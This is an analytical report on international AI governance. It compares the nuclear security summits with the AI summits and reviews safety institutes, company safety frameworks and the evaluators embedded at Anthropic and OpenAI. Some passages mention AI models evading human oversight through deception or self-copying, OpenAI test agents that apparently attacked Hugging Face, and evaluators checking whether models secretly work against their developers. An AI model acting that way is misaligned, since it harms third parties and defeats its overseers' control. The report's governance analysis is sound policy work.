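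The IAEA's conferences on nuclear security have lasted longer. Ministers first attended in 2013 and met again in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The Americans hoped that countries would bring new pledges to these conferences, as they had to the summits, but they mostly did not. More ministers came in 2020 than in 2016, but fewer came in 2024, when governments failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. More than 70 countries instead supported a statement by the conference's presidents. The next conference is due in 2028.

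Some gift baskets are still active. Belgium and the United States lead one on "insider threats", meaning theft or sabotage by a facility's own staff, and participants from more than 50 countries attended its symposium in March 2024. Britain leads another on transport security, and Norway leads one on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Each has a government that organises the work. Most of the other circulars have stagnated.

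The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit whose index has rated countries' nuclear security since 2012. The Express Tribune's *World must do more to curb nuclear terror threat* reported that the index found progress slowing even before the last summit. The 2020 edition still described substantial improvement between 2012 and 2018, followed by a marked slowdown over the next two years. According to Neakrase, who works for the organisation, that edition linked the slowdown to the end of the summits. The pandemic is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because most of those two years came before it.

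The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2023 report found that nuclear security was regressing for the first time. Half of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material had cut back on measures that reassure others about their security, such as hosting foreign reviewers. Political instability had also grown in many of them, which no summit could have prevented. The organisation's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security* reports that countries in the Global South without such material made their largest gains since the summits ended. Most of these countries had never attended a summit. The 2026 report, summarised in the organisation's *What does nuclear security leadership look like?*, finds declines in the United States and Russia while other countries take the lead.

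The organisation supported the summits while they ran, so it has some incentive to credit them with the earlier progress. Its figures also cannot separate the effect of losing the summits from that of worsening relations between the great powers over the same years.

### Did the summits depend on Obama?

The timing is the best evidence that the series ended by design. Participants knew that the 2016 summit would be the last, and it took place months before Americans elected Obama's successor. The series had not run out of hosts either, since South Korea and the Netherlands had each organised a summit. Obama's team wanted to push governments into specific actions and strengthen existing bodies, and never set out to found a new institution. Many of the results are also hard to reverse, since a country that has shipped out its highly enriched uranium and converted its reactors has little reason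 to bring the material back.

Some governments kept working on their pledges after the summits ended. In 2016 Japan and the United States announced that they would remove all the highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel from a research facility at Kyoto University. Japan later sent more than 30 kilograms of HEU to the United States despite pandemic travel restrictions, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

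Most of the evidence that the summits depended on their leader comes from the years after 2016. No head of government appears to have tried to revive them. Less than two years after the last summit, Holgate found that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. In her more recent article, she writes that efforts to carry the summits' practice of making pledges over to the IAEA "have foundered". The contact group, which was supposed to work without leaders, could not keep even senior officials engaged. Twenty-two countries had weapons-usable material in early 2026, the same number as in 2018.

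That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Countries with small stocks and no military use for them could give them up most easily, and many did so early. The nine countries with nuclear weapons are unlikely to give up their material because of a summit, so progress would probably have slowed under Obama too. Because he ended the series while still in office, nobody can know whether it would have continued after he left.

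The summits worked best for tasks that a government could finish, such as shipping out uranium or ratifying an amendment, and most of those results have lasted. They did much less for work that governments have to repeat every year, such as reviewing one another's security, and that work slowed once leaders no longer had to report on it. Testing new AI models is also recurring work. In this reference's terms, the series was only partly absorbed, because the five bodies continued their own work without taking over the leaders' pledges.

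The amended convention has done better than the contact group at keeping governments talking. It required a review conference after five years, and a majority of its members can request further ones. Members held the first in 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and still agreed by consensus on a substantive text. A majority then requested another, which is due in 2027.

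## The AI summits and the bodies they created

The AI summits began much as the nuclear ones had, with one leader's invitations and no treaty or permanent staff. Obama ended the nuclear summits while still in office, but the AI summits continued after Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the first one in 2023, lost power eight months later. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, Switzerland is preparing to host in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates says it will host in 2028.

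| Summit | Who signed the main statement | What governments agreed | What had gone since the previous summit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To study the risks of frontier AI together | (first summit) |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | To work on thresholds for severe risks, and to link their safety institutes | China's signature |
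| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries at first count, the EU and the African Union | To pursue inclusive and sustainable AI | The work on thresholds, and the British and American signatures |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | To take note of voluntary schemes for spreading AI | Any mention of risk |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

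Britain invited 27 other countries and the European Union to a summit at Bletchley Park. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), ministers from all the delegations, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, without China, agreed on a separate statement about safety testing.

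South Korea and Britain ran the second summit together six months later. Velasco and colleagues write that the same participants came back, but the signatories changed. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. China did attend and, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, took part in the discussions on safety. The agenda had also begun to widen. The summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) treats its three subjects as equal goals, though it gives six numbered paragraphs to safety, four to innovation and three to inclusivity.

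In Paris, safety became one topic among several. France, which co-chaired the summit with India, added work on jobs, innovation and culture. It expected more than 90 countries to attend and launched a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries backed the closing statement and that the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Their reasons were nearly opposite. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, while the British government complained that the text contained too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

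The United States and Britain both returned as signatories at New Delhi. When the declaration appeared, a day later than expected, Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsements, and the official list of the AI Impact Summit (2026) later grew to 92. China also endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list.

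The text they endorsed has little in common with the Bletchley Declaration. It covers seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and access to computing. Under each theme, the governments mostly "take note" of voluntary measures, such as a charter on spreading AI more widely, a collection of successful uses to copy and a playbook for training workers. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk", "safety" or "frontier". The passage closest to those subjects, on "secure and trusted AI", recognises the importance of security and of industry-led measures, and mentions an online collection of technical tools and benchmarks. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

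The word "frontier" still appeared in the title of a separate document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which AI companies and the Indian government announced at the summit. The first of its two promises is to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

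### What the wider agenda gained and lost

The best argument for the change is that it may give most countries more reason to attend. A government with no frontier developer on its territory can do little about the risks of frontier AI except agree that they are serious, and it has no obvious reason to send a minister every year to do that. It may have a lot to gain from cheaper computing, trained officials or models that work in its languages. The number of countries signing has more than tripled since Bletchley, and governments now compete to host the summit, which rarely happens when a series is about to end.

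Velasco and colleagues accept part of this argument. They warn that a summit only about dangers could seem too negative, and critics could dismiss it as a small club of rich countries deciding for everyone else. The nuclear summits had that problem with the countries they left out. New Delhi was the first summit in the series outside the OECD. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) credits it with bringing in more, and more varied, participants and with grounding the governance debate in real conditions. The article describes the series as running "from safety, to action, to impact".

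The wider agenda also suits the United States and China, for reasons that have little to do with safety. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the US government presented two initiatives in New Delhi: a "Tech Corps", which would send Americans abroad to give technical help with AI, and a plan to bring foreign companies into the American AI supply chain. China sent a vice minister of science and technology, who promoted his government's ideas on global governance and the benefits of open-source models. Both countries had something to offer the other delegations, which would not have been the case at a meeting about restricting their own developers.

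The argument against broadening the summits is that they covered a subject no other forum did. The G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all discuss AI, but as Velasco and colleagues pointed out in 2025, none of them dealt specifically with the most capable systems. A broader summit brings in many more companies and disputes, such as how to govern social media, and has less time for the few developers whose models might cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* observes that people who work on AI safety and ethics have moved to side events, which have become more formal as the main programme has narrowed to innovation and national champions. Side events such as AI Safety Connect give researchers somewhere to meet, but they cannot issue statements for governments.

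I put less weight on the growth in signatures than supporters of the new agenda do, if only because the two summits with a broad agenda had such different results.

The Paris summit dropped most of the frontier AI agenda, but two of the leading AI powers still did not sign its declaration. Both signed the New Delhi declaration, which required nothing of its signatories. The countries that joined after Bletchley are mostly those with the least influence over frontier developers, since the United States and China had taken part from the start. The wider agenda has probably made the summits easier to continue, but governments that have made no commitments can skip the next one without losing anything.

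### The Seoul promise on thresholds

The most specific commitment states made at any of the summits was to work on thresholds. A threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough that somebody has to act, such as when it can give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. If governments shared these thresholds, a model considered too dangerous to release in one country would also be considered too dangerous in the others.

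On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said that they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify these thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The British government announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported the news under a headline about red lines. Both descriptions were stronger than the statement, which set out a plan to collaborate on proposals but did not set any thresholds.

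It was still a reasonable start. The ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping terrorists or other non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, including by deception or by a model copying itself without permission. They also listed what an assessment might take into account, such as how well a model's safeguards resist attack and what larger system the model is part of. They did not say which country would write the first draft, who would pay for the work, or what would happen if there was nothing to consider at the Paris summit.

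The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. In November the government safety institutes met in San Francisco and agreed on general principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI, such as transparency and reproducibility. Neither exercise produced a threshold that governments adopted, and states do not appear to have submitted a joint proposal to the Paris summit. The Paris statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It did not mention thresholds, either to report progress or to set a new date. The New Delhi Declaration, a year later, did not mention them either.

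The change of government in Washington helps to explain why the Paris summit did not address the promise. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and his administration had little interest in international rules for AI. The change does not explain the lack of a draft well, because the other governments had had eight months by then, nearly all of that time while Joe Biden was president. The science was also immature. The Seoul signatories had called for more empirical data on some of the risks, and a government that knows exactly how a model could help to make a weapon may not want to publish the details. But these obstacles would more likely have led to a weak or partial proposal than to none.

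The most likely cause is that nobody was responsible for the task. South Korea and Britain had secured the promise, and France, which had to receive the proposals, was planning a different kind of summit. At the nuclear summits, most leaders reported on their earlier pledges because the same host, or one in close contact with it, was going to ask about them, whereas nobody was obliged to ask in Paris. Even a successful draft would have lacked China's signature, since China had not signed the original promise.

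The idea partly survives in Europe. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the commitments that companies made at the summits. The code, published in July 2025, asks developers to define levels of risk and say what they will do at each one. Because each developer chooses its own levels, they are not the shared thresholds that ministers described in Seoul. The leaders who joined the Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026 again asked for capability thresholds, outside the summit series, but did not specify any.

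### A series with no permanent organiser

The fate of the Seoul promise illustrates the problem that Velasco and colleagues had set out to solve in a memo published on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. One of them, Henry de Zoete, had led the British government's preparations for the Bletchley summit, and organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop for the memo. The memo's many contributors also included people from Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and CeSIA, though not all contributors agreed with every recommendation.

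An international organisation normally starts with an agreement between states that creates a secretariat, which then organises meetings, as with the UN's annual climate conferences. The AI summits would have to do this in reverse, starting as a series of meetings and gradually acquiring an organisation. Until then, each host chooses the guests and the agenda, hires its own staff, and decides how much to hand over to the next host.

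This freedom has advantages. Presidents and prime ministers put effort into a summit that they can shape, and their effort is what extracts promises from the other participants. Velasco and colleagues were therefore wary of a large bureaucracy, and proposed four fairly modest changes:

- A small permanent team would stay with the series from one summit to the next, keeping records and following up commitments, while each host added its own staff. The memo preferred this to a secretariat inside an existing body such as the OECD, partly because China is not an OECD member.
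- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, as successive presidencies of the EU Council do, and keep to an agenda covering several years.
- The summit would have two tracks. The first would bring together countries with significant AI capabilities and the leading companies to deal only with advanced AI. The second would be open to many more countries, and the host could fill it with whatever topics it liked.
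- Between the annual summits, officials and scientists from the core group would hold a technical meeting to review new evidence and check progress on earlier promises.

The memo proposed the two tracks to resolve the dispute over the agenda. India could have held its summit on access and skills without giving up the one on frontier risk. The tracks would also have been the hardest part to negotiate, because someone would have had to decide who belonged in the first one. The memo's tentative list had 15 countries and the EU but left out Switzerland, even though the memo also said neutral venues were preferable. Because it proposed that only members of the core group should host, the next summit could not have gone to Geneva.

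Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published an update in July with the same title, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They credit the series with growing in size and reach and with naming hosts through 2028, but find that it still relies on informal governance, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. They ask for the same four changes.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
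| --- | --- |
| A small permanent team | Not adopted |
| Three successive hosts planning together | Not adopted as a rule; France and India shared the chair in 2025, and Switzerland says it will work with the Emirates |
| Separate tracks for frontier AI and wider topics | Not adopted |
| Technical meetings of a core group between summits | Not adopted; Switzerland plans preparatory events open to everyone |

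The joint chair in Paris was a last-minute decision, according to a Swiss official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday* (2026), although it looked like a step towards shared planning. India did not repeat the arrangement with Switzerland. The choice of hosts is no more orderly. Countries state their interest early and then negotiate with others who want the same year. An Indian official compared the early declaration to "putting your handkerchief on a bus seat to reserve it".

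The summits have no permanent secretariat, and a non-profit has volunteered to do some of the work one would normally do. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) announced that the organisation would track what participants had promised at past and future summits and hold regular calls to prepare for the next one. It has no power to put broken promises on a summit's agenda, though it can publish a list of them.

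A permanent team might not have saved the work on thresholds. It could have circulated a draft and reminded ministers of the deadline, and it would at least have recorded that they missed it. But it could not have made the Trump administration want shared limits. The 2025 memo similarly ranks sustained political will above any particular design. The case for the proposals is stronger for the months when political will existed but nobody acted on it.

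### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety has returned to the official description, but only as part of the second priority, and the description does not mention frontier models. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN for ten years, is in charge of the summit's direction. The Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the event, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

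Switzerland seems more interested in the design problem than earlier hosts were. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) quotes the Swiss minister Albert Rosti as saying that Switzerland wanted to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue". The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, a yearly conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. The agency has permanent staff, which the summits lack. The schedule could make it easier for smaller delegations to attend both events, but it could also make the summit look like an extension of a technology fair.

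The Swiss president said in New Delhi that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* treated the Emirati role as announced but not confirmed; no body exists to confirm it. With two hosts lined up, the series is unlikely to end before 2028, but the summits are getting further apart. The second came six months after the first, the third almost nine months after the second, and the fourth a year after the third. The fifth, in Geneva, is due sixteen months after the fourth.

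By this report's definitions, the summit series is stalled on frontier AI. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) looks to the UN's new dialogue on AI to supply the accountability that the New Delhi summit left out. If it did, another body would be taking over the summits' original task.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report that has stayed closer to the original subject than the summits have. Chaired by Yoshua Bengio, it reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the available safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support the same text.

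An interim edition appeared just before the Seoul summit as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second in early February 2026 before the New Delhi summit. The team also published two short updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was going out of date too quickly. In 2025, Velasco and colleagues described the project as overseen by 75 experts and supported by 30 countries, the UN and the EU.

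The summits gave the International AI Safety Report its deadlines and an audience. In Seoul, ministers resolved to advance future editions, which is about as close as the report has come to a mandate. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention it, although the second edition had appeared about two weeks earlier. The United States reportedly declined to back that edition. The report still came out because its secretariat, housed in the British government's AI institute, did not depend on a summit communiqué.

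The British government pays for and staffs the report, so the report can survive other governments' indifference. This dependence is also its main weakness, because a British minister looking for savings could end the report without consulting the others. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has a formal mandate from the General Assembly, has begun to cover some of the same topics, and that would make ending the report easier to justify.

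### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), a smaller group of leaders signed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, and in a statement the next day, ministers promised to share testing methods and data. These statements led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU.

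The members' most practical work has been testing models together. Different laboratories can run what they believe is the same test and get different scores, because they phrase the questions differently or use different settings. If governments are ever to rely on one another's results, they first have to find and remove such differences. The network ran three exercises in its first year:

- In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on its ability to work in several languages, and on whether it invented facts when summarising a text.
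- The second, which members reported on in June 2025, tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers still had to check the AI systems that graded the answers.
- The third, in mid-2025, moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

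These modest experiments used models that anyone could download. They did not require companies to hand over unreleased systems or governments to share what they knew about weapons. But unlike the summits, they gave the institutes' staff a reason to talk every few weeks.

Several of these bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February, days after the Paris summit, and put more emphasis on crime and national security. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to help American companies and guard against burdensome foreign rules. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator. Singapore's institute has kept its old name.

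The new names reflect a real change of emphasis, especially in Washington, but the core activity has changed less. Testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack is much the same work whether it is called safety, security or standards. The renaming may have kept the United States in the network, since an administration that had rejected "AI safety" as a slogan could still support better measurement. All the original members still belonged to the network at the end of 2025.

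The technical bodies have so far outlasted the agenda that created them. States stopped discussing risk thresholds at the summits after May 2024, while the International AI Safety Report reached its second full edition and the AI safety institutes continued testing. These bodies have lasted mostly because national governments had already given them staff and budgets, so they did not need a new promise every year. Their record is short, though, and both the report and the network of institutes now depend heavily on Britain.

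The network's membership also limits what it can do. China does not belong to it, and Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that a summit series relying too much on the network could discourage China from taking part. The institutes can establish that a model helps with a cyberattack more than the previous one did, but somebody with political authority has to decide how much help is too much. Ministers in Seoul had planned to answer that question by February 2025.

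## Pledges by AI companies

On 21 May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set their own risk thresholds. The next day, ministers in Seoul said they would work on shared thresholds. Most of the companies published something, but the ministers never produced a joint proposal. The companies had the models, the staff who understand them, and the test results, all of which the ministers lacked.

Outsiders can test a finished AI model, but some dangers appear earlier in its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the one behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier. The risk also depends on how well a company monitors its own use of a model. To limit these risks, governments need either the legal power to inspect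 companies or the companies' cooperation. So far they have relied mostly on cooperation.

Voluntary cooperation by AI companies is fragile. A company that delays a model may lose customers and staff to competitors that do not. It can also rewrite its own policy at any time, and nobody can fine it for breaking a voluntary promise. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

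### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. A framework describes which severe risks the company tests for, the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The strongest promise, reported in Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not mitigate the risks. But each company sets its own threshold, runs the tests and judges the results.

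Four more companies joined later, making 20. About twelve of them had published a framework by around the Paris summit, according to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. xAI's was only a draft. METR's count was still twelve at the end of 2025, and none of the three Chinese signatories was on its list. The deadline therefore seems to have prompted companies that were willing to publish, and to have had little effect on the others once it had passed.

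Independent graders gave the content of the frameworks low marks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks between 8 and 35 per cent against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall grade above C+, and none above a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI. The institute campaigns for stricter limits, so its grades may be harsh, but Stelling's study used a different method and also found large gaps.

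No dedicated body administers the commitments. The UK government last updated the official record, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, when it added more signatories. The practice of publishing frameworks is more likely to last than the commitments themselves, because a California law has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026. The European code of practice contains a similar provision.

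### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to do so if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic later qualified this commitment. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them.

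In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer study the most capable models. It also thought that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a foreign state. It had hoped that governments would turn policies like its own into rules for everyone, but the US federal government had not done so. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular Risk Reports instead, and outsiders review some of the reports.

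Critics replied that the pledge mattered most when competitors were close behind, which is when Anthropic now says it would not apply. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when people would become alarmed.

Anthropic is probably right that its competitors would not have stopped. But this was just as foreseeable in 2023, when the pledge helped the company present itself as unusually careful. As competition increases, a company would lose more by pausing alone, so it is most likely to withdraw a promise to pause shortly before it would have to act on it. A pledge that applied to all the leading developers would reduce this problem, though somebody would have to check that they all kept it.

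### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it, and it has an executive director and a small staff. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropists announced more than $10 million for a fund that gives grants to independent safety researchers.

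In March 2025, the Forum announced its most practical achievement, an information-sharing agreement that all its members had signed. Members can use it to warn one another about attackers, dangerous capabilities, and vulnerabilities in their models. Competitors are usually reluctant to share such information, and a standing agreement saves them from negotiating one during an emergency. The Forum also publishes technical reports on subjects such as writing a safety framework and testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

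The Forum has its own staff, regular income and work between meetings, which brings it closer to being consolidated than anything else the companies have set up together. It has lasted partly because it requires little of its members, neither setting thresholds for them nor punishing them for breaking promises. As an association of competitors, it might face problems under competition law if it told them to slow down. All its members are American, so Chinese and European developers are not represented.

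### Planning for failure

Mengesha's paper addresses a gap left by both the frameworks and the Forum. Frontier safety policies describe how a company will prevent a disaster, through tests before release and limits on use, but include little about what companies, cloud providers and governments should do together when prevention fails. In a crisis, these organisations would have to discuss the most important questions for the first time, or act without knowing each other's plans.

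Mengesha explains the gap as a collective action problem. Everyone benefits if the industry can cope with a failure, but the burden falls on whichever company slows down or pays for staff to stand by. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits what managers can do later. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that uncertainty makes this worse. When players do not know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, they contribute too little to avoid it, even if they would all prefer to cooperate.

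Other fields have dealt with parts of this problem. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The IAEA has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, which avoids disputes over terms during an incident. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of each type of critical infrastructure.

For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry:

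1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems.
2. Companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and conflicts, and suggests changes.
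4. Exercises and real incidents then show which scenarios need revision.

A company with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing. It could also post a bond and forfeit the money if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred. A basic version would need only scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, and it could start in one country or among a few companies.

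The paper acknowledges that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, companies might file plans they do not intend to carry out, and officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. Sharing sensitive details with foreign rivals would be even harder, and the paper describes global coordination as unlikely under present conditions. It also does not say who would take the first step. The bond is the most attractive part of the design but the least likely to appear in a voluntary version, since a company has little reason to put up money that it can only lose.

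An attack in July 2026 shows why such plans would help. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. For several days, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, and OpenAI, which could stop the agents, did not know they were responsible.

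### From the break-in to the September pledges

In the same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for international coordination. The head of Anthropic reused the letter's title in an essay in September. No organisation with its own staff or mandate appears to have resulted from the letter by early December.

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, after researchers had left his company, Anthropic, and warned publicly about AI. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. On the same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment and give evaluators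 "employee-like access".

The first step has made the most progress, probably because a company can take it without waiting for others. There is little sign of the second. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make it harder to slow down.

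### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Negotiations over the evaluators' terms were difficult. Both companies feared that the findings would leak trade secrets, so they sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators often need such secrets to judge a risk. Anthropic became more flexible in the later talks, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work. OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

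| Company | Evaluator | Work | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
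| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Testing models, including by trying to make them misbehave | More limited rights than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with confidential details removed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Findings for both the company and the public |
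| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the September promise, although METR cannot see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks to spot dangerous risks early. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. Its biggest weakness is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic selected METR and could presumably decline to continue.

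OpenAI's programme is narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

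According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That right helps readers see where evidence is missing, though they still don't have the evidence.

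Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because OpenAI grants access according to each project's needs, while employees have much less restricted access. He adds that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman had promised.

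In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, which worried some evaluators' contacts. A spokesperson said the three had broken the company's rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators.

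No assessment from the new arrangements appears to have come out by early December. METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November, but Anthropic says this work began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. The reports are still the best available evidence of what deep access can produce. METR spent about eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

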